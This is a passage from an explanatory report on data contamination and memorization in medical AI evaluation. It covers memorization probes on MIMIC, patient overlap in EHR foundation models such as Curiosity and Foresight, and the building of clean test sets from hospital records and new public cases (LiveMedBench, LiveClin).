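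Li and colleagues tested three models for memorization because text derived from MIMIC circulates widely. They cut 200 radiology reports at the midpoint of the findings section and asked each model to continue. They compared each continuation with the real second half and, as a control, with a random report from the same collection. Radiologists reuse many phrases, so a continuation suggests memorization only if it matches the real text better than it matches the random report.

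| Measure | Nemotron-550B (open weights) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average longest match with the real text, in tokens | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Average longest match with a random report, in tokens | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Exact 10-gram matches with the real text | 0% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| Exact 10-gram matches with a random report | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two proprietary models showed a weak signal of memorization. The longest match was twelve tokens, which could come from a standard reporting template, and the samples for these two models were small. Li and colleagues conclude that the results don't establish memorization but don't rule out prior exposure. They add that no probe of this kind could rule out exposure that influenced a model without making it recite text.

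The use of random reports as a control is another reason for caution. The two halves of a chest X-ray report describe the same chest, while a random report may describe a different kind of scan. Even a model that had never seen MIMIC should therefore match the real second half better than the control. Nemotron's average match was nearly twice as long on the real text, although it reproduced no 10-gram. Reports on the same kind of scan with similar findings would make a better control.

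Li and colleagues give two reasons to think that contamination doesn't explain their benchmark results. The first is that Nemotron, the model without a contamination signal, was not the weakest one they tested. But it did score lowest of the three models they probed, with an F1 of 0.25, compared with 0.28 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-5.5. F1 combines the share of listed diagnoses that were right with the share of right diagnoses that were listed. Nemotron beat Claude on a subset of 1,000 visits, so the ranking isn't good evidence either way.

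Their second reason is better. A model that had memorized these patients' records should be able to name diagnoses that the admission record doesn't state, but without fine-tuning, the general models found only 9–31% of them. This makes a large benefit from memorization unlikely. It doesn't exclude a small one, because MIMIC stores the diagnoses in a separate table, and a model could have been trained on the reports without the diagnoses.

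### One patient in several datasets

Even if a hospital has never shared a record, a model may have trained on the same patient's data from somewhere else. A person with a rare cancer might have records at a local hospital and a specialist center, an entry in a registry, and a published case report. The case report describes the same illness in different words from the hospital record, so a search for n-gram overlap would probably miss the match.

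Two hospitals in the same city can also share patients. *TWICE* (2026), a study of intensive-care patients at Mass General Brigham in Boston, mentions an earlier model trained on 1.7 million patients from that health system. Some people have probably been patients both there and at the Boston hospital that MIMIC's records come from, although MIMIC would normally count as an outside test for that model.

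Removing identifiers makes this kind of overlap very hard to find. MIMIC removes names and shifts dates to protect patients, but this also prevents researchers from matching its records with other datasets. Someone with access to the identifiers has to do the matching before they are removed. Epic, which makes one of the most widely used EHR systems, does this for Cosmos, its pooled research dataset. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek et al., 2025) explains that Cosmos combines each patient's records from 310 health systems into one. This makes a true patient-level split possible within Cosmos, but it doesn't reveal copies held elsewhere.

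### Models trained on whole populations

Some models learn from coded medical events instead of text. Software turns each patient's record into a sequence of diagnoses, test results, drugs and time gaps, and the model learns to predict the next event. The model can then simulate many possible futures from the same point in a patient's record. The share of simulations that include a heart attack, for example, is the patient's estimated risk of having one.

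Early models trained on patient records covered single institutions. *Foresight* (2022) had separate models for two London hospital trusts and for MIMIC-III. Three years later, Waxler and colleagues built their Comet models from the records of 118 million adults in the Cosmos database, using a random 90% of patients for training and keeping 10% for testing. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes Comet's successor, which also covers children and was trained on 172 million patients, with another 19.1 million held out.

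The patient-level split keeps the records of the 19.1 million test patients out of training, but these patients come from the same pool of health systems and the same years as the training patients. To test predictions of death, the researchers used visits from 2022 and 2023, while the training data run to April 16, 2025. The model could therefore learn from other patients how treatments and epidemics developed in those years. This probably makes the test easier than predicting events after the training data end, though it isn't contamination in the strict sense. Waxler and colleagues left splits by time to future work, and Nagarathnam and colleagues call for prospective studies in unseen settings and periods.

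Hospitals that want to check the model locally may have trouble finding patients it hasn't trained on. Twenty organizations are working to validate Curiosity, which Epic plans to build into its EHR software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. Any organization that contributes to Cosmos will be able to use Curiosity, so its users will largely be hospitals whose own patients may be in the training data. If such a hospital picked old records at random, the model would have trained on about nine in ten of the eligible patients.

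The hospital could ask Epic which of its patients were held out. It could also test only on events after April 16, 2025. The model might then have trained on a patient's earlier history, but not on the outcome it had to predict. The held-out group has to stay the same across model versions. If a developer drew a new random split for each version, about 90% of the old test patients would end up in the new training set.

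England's Foresight project, which grew out of the earlier London work, used data from nearly the entire population. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports records from about 57 million people, with over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. If all of these people were in the training data, the only unseen patients in England would be newborns, new arrivals and the few people whose records were missing. Researchers could still test the model on later years or in another country, and NHS England lists tests in other nations among its aims.

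King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) says that the researchers rigorously test all predictions against real outcomes. It doesn't say which patients or years they use. medConfidential, a British medical privacy campaign group, disputes the project's success. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that the preprint for a flagship model, apparently Foresight, itself confirms there is no evidence of success.

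Foresight and the patient records it was trained on stay inside NHS England's secure environment. This is good for other tests, because these copies of the records are unlikely to leak into commercial models, but it also prevents outsiders from probing Foresight. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* explains that NHS staff must check any results before they leave the environment. The project was still on hold in July 2025.

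### What the study of record memorization measured

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested whether such a model reveals information about the patients it was trained on. Their team, which included researchers from MIT and the Broad Institute, used EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV. They knew which records it had seen, so they could compare its output with the originals. They devised six tests:

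- **Reconstructing a record.** The model received nothing, a patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of a record, and generated the next 100. Longer prompts brought the output closer to the real record. The closest matches were mostly routine lab tests with normal results.
- **Revealing a sensitive diagnosis.** The researchers removed codes directly related to the diagnosis from the prompt. For infectious diseases, the AUROC rose from 0.548 with age alone to 0.742 with 50 codes.
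- **Reading the model's internal summary of a patient.** A second model tried to predict sensitive diagnoses from this summary and did no better than chance.
- **Recognizing training patients.** The researchers scored 10,000 records by how likely the model found their least expected events, much as Min-K%++ does for text. Training records scored slightly higher than others, but the difference was not statistically significant.
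- **Changing personal details.** In two examples where the model had correctly predicted a sensitive diagnosis, it made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern.
- **Looking at small groups.** Prompts with an age and a code that appeared only once in the training data produced two results that the researchers found concerning, although the codes themselves strongly hinted at the diagnosis.

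The first two results could come from memorization or from ordinary medical knowledge. A model that has learned general patterns of disease should predict better from 50 codes than from an age, even for patients who were not in its training data. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, which the researchers consider a reasonable inference. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its simulations for a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and the researchers flagged this for further checks because the prompt contained so little evidence.

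The most relevant test here, the one for recognizing training patients, failed to separate known training records from others, even with up to 1,024 tokens from each record. A hospital therefore couldn't use this method to certify that a model hadn't seen its patients. The study didn't measure whether training on test patients changes a model's scores.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that there is little risk of harm if an attacker must already know a dozen of a patient's lab results to extract information from a model. This is sensible for privacy, but a clinical test normally gives the model a long and accurate history, which is just the kind of prompt that could trigger the output of a memorized record.

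Larger models may behave differently. Curiosity has 4.3 billion parameters and was trained on about two and a half passes over its data, so it had more than one chance to memorize each record. Epic (2026) says that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information, but a model could still have memorized a medical history without the patient's identity.

### How fresh records lose their value

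Testing a hosted model on unseen patient records can expose those records to the model's provider. Lu and colleagues tested three proprietary models through their official APIs (the interfaces through which software sends text to a company's models), so each evaluation sent both reports in a pair to the provider. A hospital that tests a hosted model on fresh notes also has to send them to the provider, and what happens to the notes after that depends on the hospital's contract and account settings.

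A provider may keep prompts for a limited time to investigate misuse and still promise never to train on them. If it keeps that promise, its next model won't see the patient records in those prompts, but the hospital can't control the stored copy. If the terms allow training, the hospital should treat the records as used. The same applies when a doctor pastes a note into a personal chatbot account, which the hospital may never find out about.

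The answers need more protection than the questions. If a hosted model grades the test, its provider receives the answers as well as the patient's record. Li and colleagues graded *EarlyDx* with an open-weight model, which a hospital could run on its own computers. The answers would then stay in the hospital even if the model being tested were hosted elsewhere.

A new note that no model has seen may still contain AI-written text, because many clinicians now use AI scribes, which turn a recorded conversation into a draft note for the doctor to edit. If the task is to summarize the visit and that note is the reference standard, a model similar to the scribe could score well just by writing in the same style. The scribe's mistakes could also be treated as correct answers.

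Model-written text can also cause false positives in memorization probes. A language model tends to assign high probability to text in its own style, so a likelihood-based probe might flag an AI-drafted note as memorized even if the model has never seen it.

Patient records contained some machine-written text before AI scribes. In *EarlyDx*, 74% of visits include an interpretation of the patient's heart tracing (ECG), taken from the ECG machine's measurements. Li and colleagues accept such an interpretation as evidence for a diagnosis. But AI scribes can write the whole account of a visit, including what the patient said.

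Even the newest admissions in MIMIC-IV date from 2022, before clinicians commonly used language models to draft notes. Its notes are therefore very probably human-written, but developers have had years to train models on them. Notes from this year are less likely to have been used in training but more likely to have been drafted by AI. A hospital can reduce the second problem by using its system's logs to identify notes that began as AI drafts, then excluding them or reporting their results separately. Lab results, scans and later outcomes are also safer reference standards than the wording of a note.

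### What can be established instead of "never seen"

Nobody outside the company that developed a closed model can prove that the model has never seen a particular record. Testers can present several kinds of evidence that it hasn't, but each kind has weaknesses.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The events took place after the model was finished | Unannounced model updates; old text copied into new notes |
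| List of training patients | The patient was not in the developer's own training set | The same person under another identifier; data used to train the base model |
| Custody history | Who has held the records and where they have been sent | Copies that nobody logged; the patient's records at other hospitals |
| Contract | The provider promised not to keep the records or train on them | A breach or mistake that the hospital can't detect |
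| Memorization probe | A positive result can reveal exposure | A negative result says little |

A record's date is usually the strongest evidence that a model hasn't seen it, because no model can train on an event that hasn't happened yet. It is safer to compare that date with the release date of a fixed model version than with its knowledge cutoff, since developers may add newer material in the later stages of training. But doctors often copy old text into new notes, so a note from this month can contain sentences from years ago. For models trained on patient records, the outcome must be new, because the patient's history may be old.

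For older records, the custody history matters most. A dataset that has stayed on one hospital's computers, with a log of everyone who opened it, is much less likely to have leaked than one that hundreds of researchers have downloaded. A contract adds a legal remedy and gives the provider a reason to be careful. Probes work best as a last check, because a clear positive result should rule a dataset out even if its paperwork shows no problems.

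A careful tester can combine these and report, for example, that all admissions came after the model's release, that the records went only to a provider that had agreed not to keep them, and that probing the model turned up no sign of memorization. Readers can judge these statements more easily than a claim that the records are "unseen".

### Buying unseen data

The shortage has created a market. Protege, a company that supplies healthcare data to AI developers, sells seven datasets for evaluation, covering areas such as cancer, heart disease and the sorting of patients' messages by urgency. In its announcement, the company says that the datasets contain real patient cases and don't overlap with training datasets, but it doesn't explain how it established this. No seller could check its datasets against every model's training data, because most developers keep that data secret.

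Protege promotes its own product by criticizing public healthcare benchmarks. It counts more than 800 of them and says that fewer than 5% meet its criteria for transparency and quality, and that fewer than 10% combine different kinds of data, such as notes and scans. It also complains that datasets reuse or translate one another, which is a fair criticism. But the percentages are Protege's own, and the company benefits if buyers distrust free benchmarks.

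The company also sells training data, which is a conflict of interest but may also be an advantage. If it keeps good records, it can check whether a patient in an evaluation set was also in any training set it has sold. A buyer should ask it to check for matching patients as well as matching files, because a scan and a note from the same person can be in different products.

The hospitals that supply the data are another possible source of overlap. Protege says that hospitals keep ownership of their data, so a buyer should ask whether they can license the same records to other companies and whether they contribute to a pool such as Cosmos. The buyer should also find out who has already bought the evaluation set and whether those customers ran it on hosted models, because a set that was clean when first sold may no longer be clean.

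The contract can make some of the seller's answers binding. It could require the seller to keep these patients out of all future training products, disclose every earlier sale, and let an independent auditor compare patient identifiers. Before paying, the buyer could also ask for the dates of the records and run a contamination probe on a small sample, preferably using an open model on its own computers to avoid exposing the data. If the seller refuses all of this, the claim that the records are uncontaminated is unsupported.

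## Building a test set from hospital records

Even when a hospital's records probably weren't in a model's training data, test builders still have to turn them into a fair test. They define the task and the patient group, choose sites and dates, separate test patients from training patients, and remove names and other identifiers. Independent clinicians then decide the correct answers. Finally, the builders remove any information that nobody had at the time of the decision and freeze the set. A mistake at any of these steps can distort a score as much as contamination can.

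The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, addresses several of these steps in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It asks companies to show that their test data are independent of the training data and, in general, come from different clinical sites. It also asks them to describe the controls that keep the test data away from the model's developers. The FDA generally considers a single site inadequate and suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate.

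The guidance was still a draft at the end of November 2026, and it won't bind companies even when it is final. FDA had the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. The agency then made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### The task and the patients

Builders should start by writing down the decision the model will support, including who makes it, when, and what they know then. For example, the task "List the five most likely diagnoses for an adult about to be admitted from the emergency department, using only what staff had recorded by then" determines which records to collect and which entries are too late to include. "Diagnose emergency patients" is too vague to determine either.

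Test set builders often make the mistake of keeping the patients whose records are easiest to process. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, started with 264,058 emergency and urgent admissions from MIMIC-IV and kept 27,489. Among other steps, they left out injuries, mental illness and transfers, and capped each of the 50 most common diagnosis groups at 600 cases. That suited their study of how benchmark construction changes scores, but a hospital that filtered its own records this way would measure accuracy on a mix of patients that no emergency department sees. Builders can catch this problem by counting the patients lost at each filter and comparing the age, severity and outcomes of those kept and those dropped.

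Quality filters can have a similar effect. FDA gives the example of two phone apps that use the same model to diagnose a skin disease, but one rejects more photos as poor quality. Many of the rejected photos may be usable but difficult, so the stricter app looks more accurate. Suppose each app receives the same 1,000 photos. App A rejects 150 and gets 90% of the other 850 right, while app B rejects 50 and gets 86% of the other 950 right. FDA recommends also calculating a worst case in which the model fails on every rejected photo. App A's accuracy then drops to 76.5% and app B's to 81.7%.

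### Separating patients, sites and dates

Builders can split training and test data by patient, by site or by time. Each kind of split leaves some overlap, so careful builders combine them.

| Split | What it prevents | What can still overlap |
|---|---|---|
| By patient | Testing on people whose records the model trained on | Scanners, note templates and local treatment habits |
| By site | Extra credit for knowing one hospital's habits | Patients treated at two hospitals; epidemics and treatments of the same years |
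| By time | Training on the outcomes that the model must predict | The same patients' earlier records; old text copied into new notes |

The hospital should split the records by patient before it removes identifiers. Zhu and colleagues kept one admission per person and then divided the people into training, validation and test groups. But hospital patient numbers aren't fully reliable. One person may have two numbers after a merger, and a newborn's chart often repeats the mother's history. Builders can catch many such cases by searching for pairs across the split that share a birth date and sex, or a long passage of text. Worked examples in the prompt should also come from patients outside the test set.

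Splitting the data by site helps expose shortcuts. The FDA mentions datasets in which every diseased case comes from the same instrument, or in which photos of melanoma include a ruler. A model can learn to recognize the instrument or the ruler instead of the disease, and test data with the same pattern will hide the error. One check is to train a simple model on only the site and the scanner. If it predicts the diagnosis much better than chance, the diagnostic model could be using the same shortcut. A score that varies sharply between sites is another warning sign.

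All of this assumes that somebody knows where the training data came from. FDA asks companies that build on a pretrained model to specify its pretraining dataset, but a company that rents a commercial language model usually can't. In August 2026, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that raises a partial remedy. Model developers could voluntarily give FDA confidential information about the origin of their training data. Innolitics, an engineering firm that helps companies prepare FDA submissions, describes this option in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) and adds that the agency's paper lists contamination among the problems of public benchmarks. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. For now, anyone testing a closed model has to rely mainly on dates to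 show that it hasn't seen the records.

Some outcomes in new records haven't happened yet. If the task is to predict death within a year, a patient admitted four months ago can't yet be counted as a survivor. If builders count such patients as survivors anyway, the recorded death rate will fall toward the end of the collection period. A short collection period can also be unrepresentative. For example, records from January alone would contain too many influenza cases.

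### How many cases

Builders should settle the number of cases before they pay clinicians to label them. For a 95% confidence interval, a standard formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the expected accuracy and *m* is the margin of error in either direction. At 80% accuracy, a margin of 3 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03², or about 683 cases. With 100 cases, the margin is about 8 points, so a model that scores 80% could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 88%.

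The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Several notes about one patient are not, because a model that misreads one of them will often misread the others for the same reason. The required number of notes grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

Here *k* is the number of notes per patient and *r* is the within-patient correlation. The value of *r* is 0 if a model's errors on one patient's notes are unrelated, and 1 if the model gets either all of a patient's notes right or all of them wrong. With five notes per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, and the required test set grows from 683 notes to about 1,500.

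| Patients | Notes per patient | Total notes | Equivalent independent cases | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 7.8 points |
| 683 | 1 | 683 | 683 | 3.0 points |
| 137 | 5 | 685 | 311 | 4.4 points |
| 301 | 5 | 1,505 | 684 | 3.0 points |

Each additional note from the same patient adds less information. At a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of notes from one patient counts as at most 3.3 (1/0.3) independent cases. A test with fewer than about 205 patients therefore can't reach a 3-point margin, however many notes it contains. The 0.3 is an assumption, so builders should estimate the real correlation from a pilot test.

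The FDA warns that ignoring repeated observations from the same patient can make confidence intervals too narrow. One remedy it names is the bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw whole patients with all their notes, to preserve the correlation between notes from the same patient.

A comparison between two models can be more precise than either model's own score if both answer the same cases. If the test set has 683 independent cases, only one model is right on 10% of them, and one model's accuracy is 3 points higher overall, the margin of error on that lead is about 2.4 points, so the lead is probably real. With 100 cases, the margin would be about 6 points. A test set large enough for an overall score may be too small for subgroups. If a tenth of the 683 patients are over 85, the margin of error on a model's accuracy for them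 is about 9.5 points.

### Removing identifiers

US privacy rules let hospitals de-identify records either by removing 18 listed kinds of identifiers or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The first method leaves only the year of each admission, which removes much of the evidence that the admission came after a model's release. The hospital should keep the true dates in a separate, locked file so that an auditor can check them.

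Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same private offset, as MIMIC does, preserves the time between events. The main risk is that some dates are missed. If software shifts the dates in the lab tables but misses one in the free text, an operation can appear to have happened decades before a blood test that was actually done first. A program can search for such contradictions, and clinicians reading the cases will probably notice some too.

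De-identification software can also delete too much. A program that removes surnames may remove "Parkinson" or "Hodgkin" from the name of a disease, which may make the case impossible to answer. Counting disease names before and after the software runs will reveal this. To catch names the software missed, a person should read a random sample of the finished notes, and the hospital can search the whole set for names on its staff and patient lists.

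### Setting the reference standard

The people who set the reference standard often need information that the model must not have. For example, a clinician deciding whether a patient had a blood clot in the lung should look at the scan taken later that day, but the model should get only information recorded before the scan.

The FDA asks companies to report how many clinicians set the reference standard, their qualifications, what data they saw, how they resolved disagreements and how much their answers varied. It recommends that each annotator work without knowing the others' decisions. The clinicians also shouldn't see the model's output, because a plausible suggestion could sway them and raise the model's score. One sign of this is that clinicians agree with the model more often when they can see its answer.

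Billing codes are convenient because hospitals already have them. They work reasonably well for sorting thousands of admissions into broad groups, as Zhu and colleagues did. But staff assign them for payment and administration, and they can omit a diagnosis that is clear from the notes. Clinicians can estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of codes against the full record.

Free-text answers are harder to grade. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes MedHELM, a suite of 37 benchmarks for medical language models. Its developers had 20 clinicians rate 56 model outputs for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Agreement between the clinicians was only 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with the clinicians was 0.47 for a jury of three language models and 0.44 for BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity.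 The developers present the jury's result as support for using it, but with only 56 outputs, these differences are too small to show that the jury is better. The low agreement between clinicians is the bigger problem, because a model's score can depend heavily on who grades it.

Mistakes in the reference standard can also help reveal contamination. If a second review finds that 5% of a test's answers are wrong, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would score about 95%. A model that scores 99% must be reproducing most of the mistakes, and it may have seen the answers. The model and the original clinicians may instead have been misled by the same symptoms, so the next step is to read the shared mistakes.

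### Leakage inside a case

A test case built from hospital records can contain the answer. Doctors write discharge summaries after they know the diagnosis, and a summary often names it. If a benchmark gives a model that summary and asks for the diagnosis, the model can copy it. This differs from contamination because it doesn't require any exposure during training, so it can inflate the score of every model, including one whose training data include none of the test cases.

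Builders usually respond by filtering out the name of the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They gave four small open models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked them to rank 50 groups of diagnoses. Two of the descriptions contained little besides what staff knew at arrival. One gave only the patient's sex and main complaint. The other was a reconstruction that added other details from the triage nurse's record, such as vital signs, and the patient's allergies, medical history and family history.

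The other two descriptions drew on text written later. One was a summary that a language model wrote using an existing benchmark's instructions, with a filter to remove summaries that stated the diagnosis. The other was the history section of the discharge summary.

| Text given to the model | Average accuracy | Average accuracy with diagnosis terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
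| Reconstruction of what staff knew at arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Accuracy was about 14 points higher with the summary than with the reconstruction, and about 20 points higher with the discharge history. Deleting diagnosis terms lowered every score but left the gaps almost the same. The researchers then fixed a rule for success in advance and repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients, where the gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points. Writing style explains little of the difference, since accuracy rose by only 1.5 points when a language model rewrote the reconstruction as a narrative.

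Filtering out diagnosis names fails partly because other words point to the same diagnosis. "Melena", the black stool caused by digested blood, suggests bleeding in the gut, and "flatus" often appears in notes about a blocked intestine. The filter also missed diagnosis words. It rejected 34.6% of the summaries, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained one. Replacing diagnosis names with a visible placeholder is no better, because the placeholder becomes a clue.

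The 14 points are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, and the true effect could be much smaller. MIMIC doesn't include the notes that emergency doctors write at arrival, so the reconstruction lacks the patient's own account of the illness. Some of the extra information in the summaries was probably available at the bedside. The reconstruction also gave almost the same accuracy as the sex and main complaint alone, which suggests that it is a poor substitute for what a doctor learns by talking to a patient.

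Benchmark builders have worried less about leaks in the case text than about simulators leaking the diagnosis. Some benchmarks let a model order examinations, and if the real patient never had one, a simulator makes up the result, often with access to the final diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues found that giving five simulators the diagnosis changed how strongly their lab results pointed to it by at most 1.4 points. Simulators may still affect scores in other ways, but the case text deserves attention first.

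Leaked hindsight seems to distort rankings less than absolute scores. Six models that could order tests all scored higher with the benchmark-style text, but their ranking barely changed. A hospital could still use such a benchmark to choose between models, but it shouldn't expect the same accuracy in its emergency department.

A hospital that builds its own test set can make a better one than MIMIC allows, because its system usually stores the time of every entry. The builders should include only what staff could read at the decision point. For a blood test, they should use the time the result came back, since the sample may have been taken an hour earlier. A doctor may start a note when the patient arrives and finish it two days later, so if the system keeps old versions, the builders should use the one that existed when the doctor made the decision.

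A simple classifier can help find remaining leaks. Zhu and colleagues trained a basic text classifier on discharge histories, and it identified the diagnosis group in 55.9% of cases. A similar classifier that used all of the patients' real examination results identified it in only 40.0%. When the histories predict the diagnosis that much better than the examinations do, whoever wrote them may have already known the diagnosis.

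### Freezing the set

Once the cases and answers are final, the builders should give the set a version number and stop changing it. The FDA wants companies to finish their study protocol and statistical plan before testing begins, record which version of the model they tested, and justify any repeated test. These steps are meant to stop anyone from adjusting the model or the analysis after seeing the results.

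Well-meant corrections can cause the same problem. Suppose a model gets 546 of 683 cases right, or 80%. Its developers reread the 137 errors, decide that 20 of those cases are ambiguous, and drop them. The score rises to 82.4% although the model hasn't changed. Some of the 546 correct cases are probably ambiguous too, but nobody reread them. One sign of this bias is that the same model got most of the deleted cases wrong.

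If the set does contain mistakes, reviewers who can't see any model's answers should check all the cases, or at least a random sample. The builders can then release a new version and rescore every model on it. Freezing a set doesn't prevent repeated testing from making its results less reliable.

### Public, gated and private data in MedHELM

Of MedHELM's 37 benchmarks, 16 are public, 14 are private, and seven are gated, meaning that users need approval. The developers created 13 of the benchmarks, 12 of them from electronic health records. They withhold the private datasets to protect patients and to keep the data out of language models' training sets.

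To get a score on the private benchmarks, researchers submit their model through GitHub. The MedHELM team runs the model in its own secure environment and posts the results on a public leaderboard. This makes the private benchmarks sequestered data, provided that nothing leaks from there.

MedHELM's headline figure is a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins across all 37 benchmarks, including public ones such as MedQA. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini tied for first at 66%. A combined figure can hide a difference between a model's results on public and private data. For example, a model that won 70% of its comparisons on the 16 public benchmarks and 50% on the other 21 would have an overall win rate of about 59%.

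Separate rankings for each level of access would be more informative. The developers note that the private datasets can help estimate how well results on public data carry over to unseen data. A model that ranked much lower on the private benchmarks might have benefited from contamination on the public ones, or it might just be worse at the private tasks. The best comparison would therefore pair public and private benchmarks that test the same skill.

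### Questions from practicing physicians

Hospitals can also build a test from the questions that doctors ask while they work. Doctors write these questions before they know the answers, which avoids much of the hindsight found in discharge summaries. The *Nature Medicine* comparison whose benchmarks OpenEvidence called contaminated included a test of this kind, with 100 de-identified queries from physicians. Twelve clinicians judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

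TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes the study, which compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two specialized tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives some of the scores. On MedQA, Gemini led with 97.4%, while OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate. The three general models also beat both specialized tools on the physicians' queries.

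This result weakens the argument that contamination explains the general models' lead. Doctors' working questions are much less likely to be in training data than exam questions that have been online for years. If the general models had led on MedQA only because they had memorized it, they should have lost that lead on the doctors' questions. Their MedQA scores could still be inflated, since a model can be better than its rivals and still have memorized some of the questions.

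A hundred queries are enough to reveal a large difference between two groups of systems, but not to rank three similar general models. Blinding also doesn't stop clinicians from preferring a fluent or thorough answer to a more useful one. Evidence about patient outcomes would be more convincing, but Spichak, who covered the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, notes a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on whether either kind of system improves them.

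## Building a test set from new cases

Researchers without access to hospital records can build a test from public material if it is new enough. A case that first appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff can't have been in its main training data. Older public questions may already be in that data. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* cites a search that found 8-word matches for 99.21% of MedQA's test questions in the open corpus Dolma. Some of these matches may be stock phrases, but researchers are unlikely to find a large clean part of MedQA.

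The date protects a test only if the developer has disclosed the model's training cutoff. In the German study, the developers of seven of the 13 models had not. The date also offers no protection if the developer added newer material during fine-tuning, or if an earlier version of the case was already online. A case report from March 2025 may describe a patient from 2023, and the doctors may have presented the case at a conference in between. A patient can also post the same question on several forums. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) therefore advises benchmark makers to check whether their source material, or something similar, appears in common training corpora.

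### LiveMedBench: cases from medical forums

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, collect new cases every week from four online communities where verified physicians answer questions or discuss patients. Two are in English (iCliniq and the Student Doctor Network) and two are in Chinese (DXY and Medlive). The researchers keep text-only threads from January 2023 onward that have at least one reply from a verified physician. Three AI agents then filter the threads:

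- The Screener extracts the patient's facts, the main question and the physician's advice.
- The Validator checks that the question is a real medical one and that the thread contains more than half of the information needed to answer it. It also compares the advice with guidelines and research, and discards the case if any piece of advice contradicts them.
- The Controller discards the case if any extracted fact is missing from the original thread, then writes the final version.

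The Validator vetoes bad advice, but it could also veto good advice that is newer than the guidelines it retrieves. The benchmark may therefore contain less of the newest medical advice than the forums do.

Another model turns the physician's advice into grading criteria, about six per case. One criterion might reward naming norovirus as the likely cause, while another penalizes suggesting antibiotics for a viral infection. Each has a weight between −10 and 10, and

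score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Suppose a case has positive criteria worth 8, 6 and 4 points and a penalty of 5. An answer that meets the first two and triggers the penalty scores (8 + 6 − 5) / 18, or 50%. In a check on 50 cases, scores from the automatic grader, GPT-4.1, had a correlation of 0.54 with the average of two physicians' scores. When the same model gave only an overall rating, the correlation was 0.26.

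The first version has 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria. GPT-5.2 scored highest of 38 models, with 39.2%. The paper's title calls the benchmark "contamination-free", but this score covers every case since January 2023, and most of those cases are older than GPT-5.2's cutoff, which Yan and colleagues list as August 2025. The main ranking therefore has little protection from contamination.

The researchers also scored each model on only the cases that appeared after its cutoff, or after its release if the developer hadn't disclosed a cutoff. On these cases, 32 of the 38 models scored lower than on the full set. Kimi K2's score fell the most, by 3.99 points.

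Because the full set includes the later cases, these falls understate the difference between early and late cases. If a share *w* of the cases came after the cutoff, then

fall = (1 − *w*) × (score on earlier cases − score on later cases)

A 2-point fall means a 4-point gap if half of the cases are late, but a 20-point gap if 90% are. The share of late cases differs between models, so the sizes of their falls aren't comparable either.

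### LiveClin: cases from medical journals

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from case reports in PubMed Central. The first edition uses reports from the first half of 2025. OpenAI's o3 turned each report into three to six linked multiple-choice questions that follow the patient from the first visit to long-term care. A second o3 agent critiqued the questions until they met standards for accuracy and difficulty.

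| Step | Cases left |
|---|---|
| Sampling of case reports | 2,150 |
| Question writing and automatic revision | 2,092 |
| Automatic screening | 1,869 |
| Review by physicians | 1,822 |
| Balancing across 72 disease groups | 1,407 |

Balancing removed 415 cases, more than the 328 removed by all the quality checks together. The physicians rejected only 47. Their review involved 239 people and 1,772 hours of work and cost about $42,300, or $23 per approved case. Wang and colleagues estimate that each half-yearly update will cost $53,500, mostly for quality checks.

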